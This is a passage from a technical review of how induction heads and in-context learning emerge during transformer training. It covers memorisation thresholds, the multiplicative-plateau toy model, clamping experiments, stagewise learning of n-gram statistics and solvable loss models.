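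The team tested how training on more sequences per function changes a model. With up to about 16,000 functions, extra training moved the model towards memorising the functions. From about 32,000, it moved the model towards ridge regression, although memorising would still have given a lower training loss. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Added width or depth raised the threshold in small models, and weight decay lowered it in larger ones.

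These effects fit a limit on storage, but they fit a race between memorising and learning from context equally well, since a larger network may also memorise faster. Raventós and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest version of the storage explanation. If a model merely stored the functions imprecisely, it should behave like a blurred version of the memorising strategy, but the trained models did better on new functions than even the best such version.

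Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both causes in one network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ random Markov chains with 10 states each. The model can use an induction head to estimate a chain's transition probabilities from the sequence, or it can identify which of the $K$ chains generated the sequence and retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights.

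In the recognising circuit, the second attention layer averages information about neighbouring states into one vector that identifies the chain, and the last MLP uses this vector to look up the next state. Replacing this vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain made the model predict according to that other chain.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised and no induction head formed. To test whether a race between memorising and forming an induction head sets this threshold, the team changed the speed of each. Slowing only the learning of previous-state attention, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Feeding the chain's identity into the last MLP, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold. These results are better evidence for a race than a matching exponent, because the experiments changed the proposed cause directly and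 did so in a network with a real induction circuit.

Above a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, the model seems unable to memorise, however long it trains. Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first and memorising overtakes it later. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to the delay before memorising, which grows with $K$ and becomes infinite at that point. A separate estimate from the share of memorised chains gives about 5,000. In a simplified version of the recognising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP lowered the threshold tenfold, so the limit appears to come more from looking up the probabilities than from identifying the chain.

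Whether such an upper threshold exists is in dispute. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a model's predictions as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising strategy. After $n$ training steps, the weights follow from

$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma\, n^{p}\, \Delta L(K) - \Delta C(K)$$

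Here $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising in training loss, and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its extra complexity, which the team estimate from how far the code and data for each strategy can be compressed. The exponent $p$ is below 1. With three fitted constants, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the predictions of models trained on regression. More tasks raise the penalty, so memorising takes longer to prevail, but it eventually does as long as $\Delta L$ is positive.

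Wurgaft and colleagues therefore dispute the claim of Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a model closer to ridge regression. They saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, but their models were estimating the mix of colours in an urn, and Raventós and colleagues saw no drift in regression after two million steps. Under the formula, however, the delay can become practically infinite when the two strategies make nearly the same predictions, so a finite run without drift cannot rule out a later one.

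### Harder to memorise or easier to learn from context

In the race account, adding tasks does not directly help the copying circuit form. It keeps $c$ high for longer, and the formation time can never fall below what it would be with an endless supply of items. Gibson and colleagues confirm this for a real induction head, finding that above the first threshold its formation time did not depend on the number of chains. Burstiness does help directly, because it increases the number of sequences in which copying reduces the loss.

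Two theoretical studies of simplified learners agree that training on more tasks helps generalisation, but only partly agree that it makes memorising harder. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training error rises with the number of tasks, which is consistent with harder memorising. The error on test data grows during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varies the number of tasks from 24 to 192 but keeps the total number of training prompts at 1.2 million. In a learner with fixed features, more tasks improved performance on new tasks but worsened it on the training tasks. In a learner that can adapt its features, the main effect was the improvement on new tasks. Better generalisation therefore need not mean worse memorising. These results are about errors and do not show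 how soon an in-context circuit forms.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) provide strong counter-evidence in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*. They trained transformers to infer a function from examples in the context, mixing up to six kinds of function, such as linear, quadratic and sparse linear. A model trained only on linear regression made hardly any progress for 35,600 steps. A model trained on all six kinds left this plateau after 1,900 steps. Since each kind took up only a sixth of every batch, the second model had by then seen about 112 times fewer linear sequences than the first needed.

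Every regression sequence uses a newly drawn function, so neither condition has a fixed set of functions to memorise, and this speed-up cannot come from memorising becoming harder. Kim and colleagues attribute it to structure that the tasks share, which the model learns faster from a mixture. Training on different kinds of task can therefore make in-context learning itself easier, whereas adding more tasks of the same kind mainly makes memorising harder.

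Mixing does not help every task. Adding the other tasks did not shorten the plateau of Regbench, a task based on randomly generated automata, although adding Regbench shortened theirs. Kim and colleagues note a discrepancy between their finding and the induction head, so the shared structure may not be an induction circuit.

Similarity between tasks affects generalisation even when all the tasks are of one kind. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks and varied how similar the tasks were. Models trained on very similar tasks generalised poorly. The boundary between success and failure ran diagonally across a plot of task number against task similarity, so the number of tasks a model needs to generalise depends on how much those tasks differ.

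## Why a circuit with several parts forms suddenly

Repetitive text makes copying useful, but it does not explain why induction heads form so suddenly. Chen's team concluded that the data seem to push a model toward induction at a steady rate, so the suddenness must come from how the network responds. The leading explanation is that the induction circuit has several parts, and each is of little use without the others.

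### The composition argument

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, mainly study modular addition, but an appendix asks how gradient descent can find an induction circuit at all. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A previous-token head lowers the loss only if a later head uses what it writes.
2. An induction head lowers the loss only if an earlier head has written, at each position, which token came before.
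3. Gradient descent strengthens a part of the network only if making it slightly stronger lowers the loss.
4. At the start of training, the network contains neither head.
5. Therefore, gradient descent strengthens neither head, and the circuit never forms.

The circuit does form, so the argument must be wrong somewhere. Nanda's team consider three explanations. The first is that a previous-token head might initially form for some other purpose, which would make premise 1 false. They compare this to the evolution of the eye, which could begin with a light-sensitive membrane that was useful before there was a lens. The second is that random fluctuations in training may carry the network to a half-formed circuit, which gradient descent then completes. The third explanation is that premise 4 is false because rough versions of many circuits exist from the start, and training strengthens the useful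 ones. This draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks that can learn the task by themselves.

To test the first explanation, the team trained a two-layer attention-only model on random tokens with one repeated stretch, such as "7 2 8 **3 1 9** 3 8 **3 1 9** 9 2 5". Apart from the repetition, the tokens are independent, so knowing the previous token helps predict the next one only if an induction head uses it. The model still formed induction heads, and its loss dropped sharply. Induction heads can therefore form even when the previous-token head has no other use.

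Nanda's team doubt that a random walk would be enough, because an induction circuit occupies only a small region of the possible weights. They cite modular addition as evidence against it, since the circuit there grows steadily long before test accuracy improves. They favour the lottery-ticket explanation but suspect that all three contribute.

### Other uses for the previous token

Premise 1 is probably false in ordinary text, because the token before the current one often helps to predict the next. For example, "City" is more likely to follow "York" if the token before "York" is "New".

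A model also needs earlier tokens to put words back together when the tokenizer has split them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Meta's Llama 2 7B. They artificially split words that normally have a single token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The model rebuilt "poor" well but "error" badly. They then replaced the second attention layer's output at the "or" in "error" with its output at the "or" in "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the model's later representation 53% of the way from its original value to that of the word in the successful run. Three heads accounted for most of this effect, through the content they copied from the first fragment.

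The same intervention closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for ordinary two-word phrases. Writing the previous token forward is therefore useful outside induction, although Busigin and Pinter studied fully trained models and did not test whether the same heads are also part of an induction circuit.

The parts of the circuit form in different orders in different models. In the small language model studied in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the previous-token scores of two first-layer heads began to rise between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the prefix-matching scores of the induction heads rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000. In the simplified task of Muşat and colleagues, where attention to the previous token is useful only as part of the induction circuit, that attention forms last. We would expect this difference if previous-token heads reduce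 the loss on ordinary text even without induction heads, but the two models also differ in architecture and training.

### What an untrained network already does

Premise 4 fails even in the artificial tasks, because a head that has not yet learned where to look still spreads its attention over all the tokens so far. Muşat and colleagues explain how training can build on this. In their task, the context lists items with their labels, so the average of all these tokens includes the correct label. The output layer can therefore lower the loss a little by copying from the average before attention has learned anything.

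Once the output layer copies, the model predicts better if the second attention layer attends to the right place. In the text "Mrs Dursley sneezed and", if the first layer averages evenly, "Mrs" makes up half of that layer's output at "Dursley", a third at "sneezed" and a quarter at "and". Among the words after "Mrs", "Dursley" therefore has the strongest trace of it. The position of "Mrs" itself has a stronger trace still, so the match is crude, but it gives the second layer a weak signal. As the second layer improves, attending to the previous token becomes more useful for the first layer.

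There is also evidence that the random starting weights matter, as the lottery-ticket explanation predicts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained several two-layer networks from different random starts until they had all formed induction circuits. They then combined each trained first layer with an untrained second layer. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random start. All of the first layers had working previous-token heads, but these heads wrote their information into different subspaces of the residual stream, and the second layer seems to have begun with a bias toward one of them.

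Musat and colleagues tested a more explicit version of the idea by allowing only the four operations that grow appreciably in their two-layer model to change. The training curves closely matched those of the full model, so the other weights contribute little to the timing. This experiment does not show how much depends on favorable initial weights.

### Why a product starts slowly

If the parts already exist in a weak form, gradient descent can strengthen them, but it is less obvious why progress should be slow and then fast. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that extends an earlier one by Jermyn and Shlegeris. The model learns three vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product has to match a target:

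$$L = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j,k} \left(a_i^{\text{true}}\, b_j^{\text{true}}\, c_k^{\text{true}} - a_i\, b_j\, c_k\right)^2$$

The behaviour is easiest to see if each vector is a single number and the target product is 1. The loss is then $L = \frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\, bc$$

The first factor is the remaining error and the second is the strength of the other two parts. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, then $a$ learns at about 1% of the speed it would have if both were 1. If they are exactly zero, $a$ does not change at all. The composition argument describes this last case, but a network with random weights starts only near zero.

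Suppose that all three numbers start at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01:

| Step (approximate) | Each number | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 670 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.473 |
| 810 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 920 | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.119 |
| 950 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

In the first 500 steps, each number doubles but the loss falls by only about 1.4%. Between steps 810 and 950, the loss falls by about 70% of its starting value. This happens without any outside event, because each number grows faster as the other two grow, so all three speed up until the error is nearly gone.

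If $c$ is fixed at its correct value of 1 from the start, $a$ and $b$ reach 0.9 after about 300 steps instead of 950, but they still start slowly. If $b$ and $c$ are both fixed at 1, $a$ reaches 0.9 after about 220 steps. The loss then decays exponentially with no slow start, because $a$ grows at a rate of $1 - a$, which is highest at the beginning.

The point where all three numbers are zero is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If each number moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the right direction, the loss falls by about $\varepsilon^3$. With only two numbers it would fall by about $\varepsilon^2$, which is much more when $\varepsilon$ is small, so each additional part makes the plateau harder to leave. The starting values also matter more with more parts. If the numbers start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, three of them need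 about 10,000 steps to reach 0.9, while two need about 530.

### Supplying parts of the circuit ready-made

Singh and colleagues used the same approach on a real network, fixing some parts of the induction circuit throughout training while the network learned the rest. The network had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, then a query character of the same class as one of them. There were 50 classes and five labels. The team assigned labels at random for every sequence, so the model could not succeed by memorising which label went with which character.

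Random guessing among the five labels would be right 20% of the time. The network soon reached a plateau at about 50% accuracy and a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because it had learned to divide its prediction between the two labels in the context but not to choose the right one. Then the loss dropped almost to zero, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and induction heads formed. The network also did well on characters and label pairs it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general rule.

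The team fixed part of the circuit by overwriting the relevant activations with ideal values at every training step, which they call clamping. For example, they supplied the matching operation by making the induction head put all of its attention on the correct label. Gradient descent could still change everything else. The team did not freeze finished weights instead, because the experiment with different random starts had shown that the result would depend on which network the weights came from.

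The experiments used only one second-layer head, which was enough to produce the plateau and the drop:

| Supplied ready-made | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| Entire previous-token operation | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
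| Copying | Previous-token operation and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token operation and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token operation and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential fall |

"What needs to go right for an induction head?" concludes that three interacting sub-circuits cause the sudden drop in loss. The first attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward, the second matches the query with the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. Researchers had often assumed that the third was easy and concentrated on the first two. The results for matching and copying agree well with the toy model, since the network learns each smoothly when the rest of the circuit is in place, but learning both together still produces a sudden drop. The evidence for the previous-token operation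 is less direct, because the experiments never trained it alone with the other two supplied.

These results also show that sudden changes do not require composition between layers. Supplying the previous-token operation removes the need for that composition, yet a sudden drop remains because matching and copying within a single head also depend on each other. Nanda's team also saw a sharp drop in a one-layer model that had to learn ten skip-trigrams. Sudden changes apparently arise when several quantities multiply together, whether or not they are in different layers.

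### Several heads that add up

The full network formed several induction heads, but the trained network still reached 98% accuracy with only the strongest one active in the second layer. It also reached about 98% with only that head removed, because the others together made up for it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. The heads' contributions add up, so removing one head at a time can wrongly suggest that most of them do nothing.

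The team also trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but the drop came later than in the full network, so extra heads speed up learning even though they are not necessary. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form and the strongest in the full network, which fits the idea of a race between heads with different starting weights. But the order of the other heads did not match, so the heads also seem to affect each other's learning.

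Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and the strongest of them supported three different induction heads. The other five first-layer heads helped with copying by changing what the induction heads read as values. Removing these five heads' outputs while keeping the second layer's attention patterns intact reduced accuracy to 34%.

Barez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the sudden change comes from the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually. This seems to mix up two of its findings. The heads' effects add up, but a network with only one second-layer head still shows a sudden drop in loss. The clamping experiments suggest that the drop comes from the parts within one circuit, whose effects multiply.

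### How the data change the timing

Adding classes or labels delayed the drop, but for different reasons. When the team trained matching and copying separately, more classes slowed matching but had little effect on copying, while more labels slowed copying but had little effect on matching. This is likely because the network has to tell more characters apart to match them, and more labels apart to copy them. When the team supplied only the previous-token operation, both changes slowed the rest of the circuit.

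Chan's team found that more classes favour in-context learning, but in their task more classes also made memorising harder. Singh's network could not memorise the labels, so more classes only made matching harder.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might likewise delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is reasonable, but five labels are very different from tens of thousands of tokens, and a larger vocabulary also changes how often text repeats. Even in the small network, the delay was not perfectly regular. In some runs from other random starts, the network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

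### What "sudden" means

The loss can change suddenly without a sudden change in what drives it. In the example with three numbers, every quantity changes continuously. The loss falls about a thousand times faster at its steepest than at the start, but each number's growth speeds up only about 33-fold.

Each part of the circuit improves smoothly when the others are already in place, but the parts accelerate together when they have to form at the same time, as in normal training. Singh and colleagues measured copying in two ways. When they supplied perfect matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly. When they trained the network normally and supplied perfect matching only while testing each checkpoint, copying improved abruptly. In the full network, copying gets little useful gradient until matching improves, and matching gets little until copying improves.

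In principle, this lets researchers detect a sudden change before it appears in the loss. In the toy example, the three numbers have already doubled by step 500, when the loss has hardly moved. But researchers have to know which quantities to measure. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually identify these quantities by analysing the finished circuit and then look for them in earlier checkpoints, so nearly all evidence for such warnings is retrospective.

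## The simpler predictions a model learns first

A model has usually learned something by the time its loss plateaus. Singh's network, for example, had learned to divide its prediction between the two labels in the context. A stage is a period of training in which a model's predictions match those of a simpler rule like this one.

To check for a match, researchers write down the probabilities $p$ that the rule gives and compare them with the model's probabilities $q$, often using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

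$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence is zero if the model and the rule make the same predictions on every token, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Some studies check only that the model's loss equals the rule's. This is weaker evidence that the model follows the rule, because two rules can make different predictions and still have the same loss.

### From counting tokens to counting pairs

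Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Each sequence came from a new random Markov chain of order 1, so the model had to estimate the chain's probabilities from the context.

Take the sequence A C B B A C B B B A, with a vocabulary of three tokens. Three rules predict the next token as follows:

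| Rule | A | B | C | Loss if C comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| Counting tokens | 3/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 | 1.61 |
| Counting pairs | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 0.51 |

The uniform rule ignores the sequence. Counting tokens gives each token its share of the sequence so far. Counting pairs considers only what followed earlier copies of the current token, A. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that token $j$ followed token $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times that any token followed $i$, and $k$ is the size of the vocabulary, the rule gives $j$ the probability

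$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

C followed A twice and nothing else did, so C gets $(2+1)/(2+3) = 3/5$. The added 1 keeps A and B from getting zero probability after only two observations. For chains whose probabilities are all equally likely in advance, this is essentially the best possible estimate. Counting tokens does better than a uniform guess on average, because a token that has been common so far is more likely to come next, but it does worse if C comes next here.

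The models began with nearly uniform predictions and quickly moved to counting tokens. They then improved very little for a long time, until the loss dropped again, almost to the best possible value. During this second drop, their predictions moved closer to those of pair counting and further from those of token counting. By the end, the two layers formed an induction circuit, which in the example above would attend to the two Cs. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, because it reproduces how often each token followed the current one. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the length of the plateau varied slightly.

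A single layer can count tokens by attending evenly to the whole sequence and copying, so this requires no composition. One-layer transformers learned to predict from these counts but learned nothing more complex, even with eight times as much training. When the next token depended on the previous two, a two-layer model with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with predictions based on counts of token triples.

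Language models trained on natural text follow a similar order. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that their predictions correlate first with the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. These frequencies describe the whole training corpus, so the models store them in their weights, whereas Edelman's models count within each sequence. The paper also warns that models may simply favour disproportionately frequent patterns, which may happen to be the simple ones.

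Stages also appear in models that learn a grammar. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained GPT-2-style models to complete sentences from a synthetic grammar. The last three tokens of a sentence could be a group of three, or a single symbol followed by a group of two. At first the models could not distinguish these cases, and their loss closely matched the value calculated for a predictor with exactly this confusion.

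### How the simpler rule delays the better one

Counting tokens might help or hinder a model in learning to count pairs. Edelman's team tested this with two kinds of chain. In a balanced chain, all tokens are equally common in the long run, so counting them is no better than guessing. In a memoryless chain, the next token does not depend on the current one, so counting tokens is the best rule for long sequences.

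One group of models trained only on balanced chains, and another trained on a mixture of 75% balanced and 25% memoryless chains. The comparison matched the groups on the number of balanced sequences seen, so the mixed group had seen a third more sequences in total. The mixed group still took longer to reach a low loss on ordinary random chains, so the additional memoryless data slowed learning.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a similar effect in transformers trained on a mixture of chains in which each token depends on the previous one and chains in which it depends on the previous three. The larger the share of simple chains, the more training steps the models needed to learn the statistics of the complex ones. This is weaker evidence of distraction, because a larger share of simple chains also means fewer complex ones to learn from. Edelman's comparison avoids this by holding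 the number of balanced sequences fixed.

The reason for the delay is less clear. Edelman's team analysed a simplified model with a vector that sets how far back the first layer looks and a matrix that sets which tokens the second layer matches. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that the first update pushes the first layer towards the current token rather than the previous one. If the second layer still treats all tokens alike, the model then counts tokens. Balanced chains lack this strong push, which would explain why they speed up learning.

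The published version uses a different loss and different starting weights, and its first update does not change the first layer. Nearly all of the second layer's initial signal then comes from memoryless chains. This calculation alone would suggest that such chains help at first, so the experiment supports the delay better than the theory does.

The plateau also has a cause other than the simpler rule. With eight tokens, token counts are so close to uniform that the experiments needed sequences of 200 tokens to show a separate token-counting stage. With shorter sequences, the loss still had a plateau before the final drop. This fits the explanation that the model also has to form two layers that are useful only together.

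### Fixed pairs before pairs in the context

In Edelman's task, even the simpler rule uses the context. Bietti and colleagues, in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied a task where the simpler predictions come from the weights. Most of each sequence follows fixed statistics for pairs of characters, estimated from Shakespeare's text. The exceptions are a few "trigger" characters, whose next character is fixed within a sequence but can change between sequences. For example, every "a" may be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "q" in the next. After a trigger's first occurrence, the model can use the context to predict what follows it.

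A two-layer transformer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and with 95% accuracy when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. The second-layer head trained with fixed triggers worked only for those triggers, so it would do poorly on repeated random tokens, while the one trained with varying triggers worked for any repeated character.

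To follow the learning in detail, the team simplified the model until only four matrices were left to train. For the three in the induction circuit, they measured the share of inputs for which the matrix responded most strongly to the right partner. For the feed-forward matrix, they measured the divergence from the fixed statistics. The matrices appear to learn in this order:

| Matrix | What it learns |
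|---|---|
| Feed-forward matrix | Which character usually follows which |
| Second-layer output matrix | To copy the attended character to the output |
| Second-layer attention matrix | To match the current character with an earlier copy |
| First-layer attention matrix | To attend to the previous position |

When all four trained together, the model learned the fixed pairs faster than the induction circuit. The output matrix also improved early, but this alone did little to help the model predict the characters after triggers. The first two rows of the table therefore overlap in time.

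The best evidence that the model learns copying before attention comes from a second experiment, in which the team removed the feed-forward matrix and trained the model only on the predictions that need the context. They also froze some matrices at their random starting values for the first 300 updates. The attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix learned the right pairings even when it trained alone and the head spread its attention almost evenly. This agrees with the account by Muşat and colleagues, in which the model first learns to copy from an average of the context.

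The order in which the two attention matrices are learned is less certain. The second layer learned more easily with the first frozen than the first did with the second frozen, but they seemed to learn best together. The team also proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps can build the circuit, with one step on the output matrix, then one on the second-layer attention, then one on the first-layer attention. The proof fixes this order in advance, so it doesn't show that ordinary training must follow it.

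The first layer learned to attend to the previous position much sooner in training for the first 64 positions than for later ones. A trigger usually appears early in the sequence, and finding its first appearance is enough to predict what follows it later, so most of the gradient comes from early positions.

The model also learned the circuit more slowly when the data had fewer triggers or only rare ones, probably because the output matrix had fewer examples to learn from. Varying the triggers slowed learning too, probably because the attention matrices had more characters to match.

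### What the first layer's gradient contains

For an induction circuit to form, the first layer must learn to attend to the previous position. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) explains how gradient descent can do this. In its task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The parent's position is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities differ between sequences. For example, the parent in a Markov chain is the previous token, and in a list of inputs and labels, each label's parent is its input.

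The gradient on the first layer's attention from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on

$$g_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\; P(s_j = s,\ s_i = s')\right] - 1$$

Here $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a token $s$ leads to $s'$, $\mu(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in the long run, and the average is over the random chains. If $j$ is the parent, $g_{i,j}$ equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how strongly they depend on each other. Other positions are related to $i$ only indirectly, so their entries are smaller and attention to the parent grows fastest.

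With a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, the formula is simple. Let $a$ be the probability that A follows A, let $b$ be the probability that B follows B, and let $\lambda = a + b - 1$. For a single chain, the entry for looking $n$ tokens back is $\lambda^{n+1}$. If $a = b = 0.9$, the entries for one, two and three tokens back are 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41.

Averaged over chains with random $a$ and $b$, the entries are 1/6, 0 and 1/15. This probably explains why Edelman's team saw the first layer begin to look back one, three and five tokens during training, although only looking back one token is useful. The tokens one and three places back both tend to equal the current token in a chain that tends to repeat tokens, and to differ from it in a chain that tends to alternate. The token two places back tends to equal the current one in both cases, so it does not help distinguish the two kinds of chain.

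The proof assumes a much simpler training procedure than usual. Training changes only two matrices, one for attention in each layer, and the rest of the network already has its final form. The first layer starts by spreading its attention evenly, and the second starts with a weak tendency to match identical tokens. Training updates only the first layer's matrix, then only the second's. It uses the exact average loss, as if there were unlimited data, and the sequences must be long relative to the vocabulary size.

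This order conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that the second layer learns first, because the proof assumes that the second layer already does some weak matching at the start, and matching is what the other studies find the model learning first. The first layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of that initial matching, so without it the first layer would receive no signal.

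While the first layer trains, the model's predictions stay close to token counts because the second layer still spreads its attention almost evenly. The loss falls mainly when the second layer strengthens its matching. The theorem therefore does not predict how long ordinary training remains at token counting. Nichani and colleagues also trained two-layer models without these restrictions and found the same final structure. When each token had two or three parents, each first-layer head learned a different parent, but the proof does not cover this case.

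### Why a partial solution holds training up

The plateau in the example with three multiplied numbers arose because all three were still small. A model that correctly counts pairs when it should count triples can already have large weights, but Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* why it may also be slow to improve.

They trained a model on sequences where the next token depends on the previous three, and its loss stayed for long periods at the values that one would get from counting single tokens, pairs and triples. Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight $\theta_i$:

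$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \bigl(q(s) - p(s)\bigr)\, \frac{\partial \ln q(s)}{\partial \theta_i}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the model's prediction and $p$ is the true distribution. The first factor is the error, and the second is how much a small change in the weight affects the prediction.

Suppose C follows "B A" with probability 0.9 and "C A" with probability 0.1, and both pairs are equally common. A model that uses only the final A gives C a probability of 0.5. Its error is −0.4 in the first case and +0.4 in the second. If changing a weight affects the prediction in the same way in both cases, the two errors cancel and the gradient is zero. To reduce the loss, the model needs a weight whose effect depends on the token before A.

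Varre et al. prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the gradient is zero at certain partial solutions in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Long sequences make the counts exact. Large weights concentrate attention so strongly on the matching positions that a small change in the weights doesn't move any of it elsewhere. In a real model, the gradient is small but not zero, so training can eventually leave the partial solution.

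*Focus and Dilution* (2026) credits this result with explaining both the plateau and the drop, but the result explains the plateau better. It shows that training would slow down near a partial solution, but not why training gets there or how long it stays. However, a Bayesian theory of learning predicts the same stages.

### Several circuits in turn

In the tasks so far, the last step is to form an induction circuit or its extension to longer matches. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that copying cannot solve. For example, a model that has learned the capital, currency and language of many countries is given "France Paris, Spain Madrid, Japan". It has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then recall "Tokyo", which does not appear in the context.

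The experiment used artificial items instead of countries, with 64 classes, 32 labels and three tasks that assign the labels differently. Each sequence contained four examples from one task, followed by a new item as the query. A two-layer network with one head per layer formed three circuits in turn:

| Circuit | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself |
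| Labels only | About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself |
| Whole examples | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels |

At first the network ignored the context and guessed among the query's three possible labels, so it was right about a third of the time. Next it used the labels in the context without linking them to their items. Finally, the first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the network could identify the task. Accuracy jumped each time the attention patterns changed. When trained on only one task, with the query's item always among the examples, the same network formed an ordinary induction circuit.

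To explain how labels alone can help, Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler case with two tasks, one label per class and no repeated classes in a sequence. The query then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be correct. With $K$ classes, the probability of this is

$$p = 1 - \binom{K-2}{4} \Big/ \binom{K-1}{4} = \frac{4}{K-1}$$

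With 8 classes, $p$ is 57%, and guessing in the remaining cases gives an overall accuracy of 79%. With 32 classes, overall accuracy falls to 56%. Networks restricted to this circuit came close to the predicted values.

With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, although the attention measures for individual circuits still changed abruptly. Different heads could form different circuits at the same time, such as one that used only the labels and another that combined whole examples. The team suggest that the same may happen in large language models, where many heads learn in parallel and the loss curve shows no clear steps. The experiment used a small network on an artificial task, so checking whether this happens in a particular language model requires measuring that model's own heads.

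## Solvable models of the plateau and the drop

The order in which circuits appear is not enough to predict how long a plateau will last or what would shorten it, so several researchers have reduced the induction circuit to a few numbers whose behaviour they can calculate. Most of these models follow the numbers through training. A more recent one, a Bayesian theory, addresses how many training examples a network needs before copying becomes the best explanation of the data.

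### Three nested functions and a cliff

The network in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. The context holds $N = 8$ labeled items, and the network has to choose the target's label from $m = 32$ possibilities. Accuracy rises slowly and then jumps. During the slow phase the attention patterns look unstructured, but the network learns to pick one of the eight labels in the context, which raises its chance of being right from 1/32 to 1/8.

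Reddy describes this behaviour with three numbers. The first, $s_1$, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it. The second, $s_2$, sets how strongly the target attends to a label whose item matches it, and $s_3$ sets how strongly the classifier predicts the label that the second layer has retrieved. The loss is

$$L = \ln\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (m-N)\,e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,s_3, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,s_3, \qquad y = s_2\,\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+N}$$

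Here $y$ is the correct label's attention score in the second layer, $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other seven labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over the 24 labels absent from the context. The formula treats all labels as alike and ignores the noise from sampling and the items. It also assumes that $N$ other tokens always compete for a label's first-layer attention, although the real number depends on the label's position.

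If all three numbers start at zero, $y$ is zero, and $z$ is zero whatever the value of $s_3$. Raising $s_3$ can therefore only rule out the absent labels, which lowers the loss from $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$ towards $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The initial slope for $s_3$ is only about 0.04, and the slopes for $s_1$ and $s_2$ are exactly zero. $s_2$ begins to receive a gradient once $s_3$ has grown, and $s_1$ begins to receive one once $s_2$ has grown.

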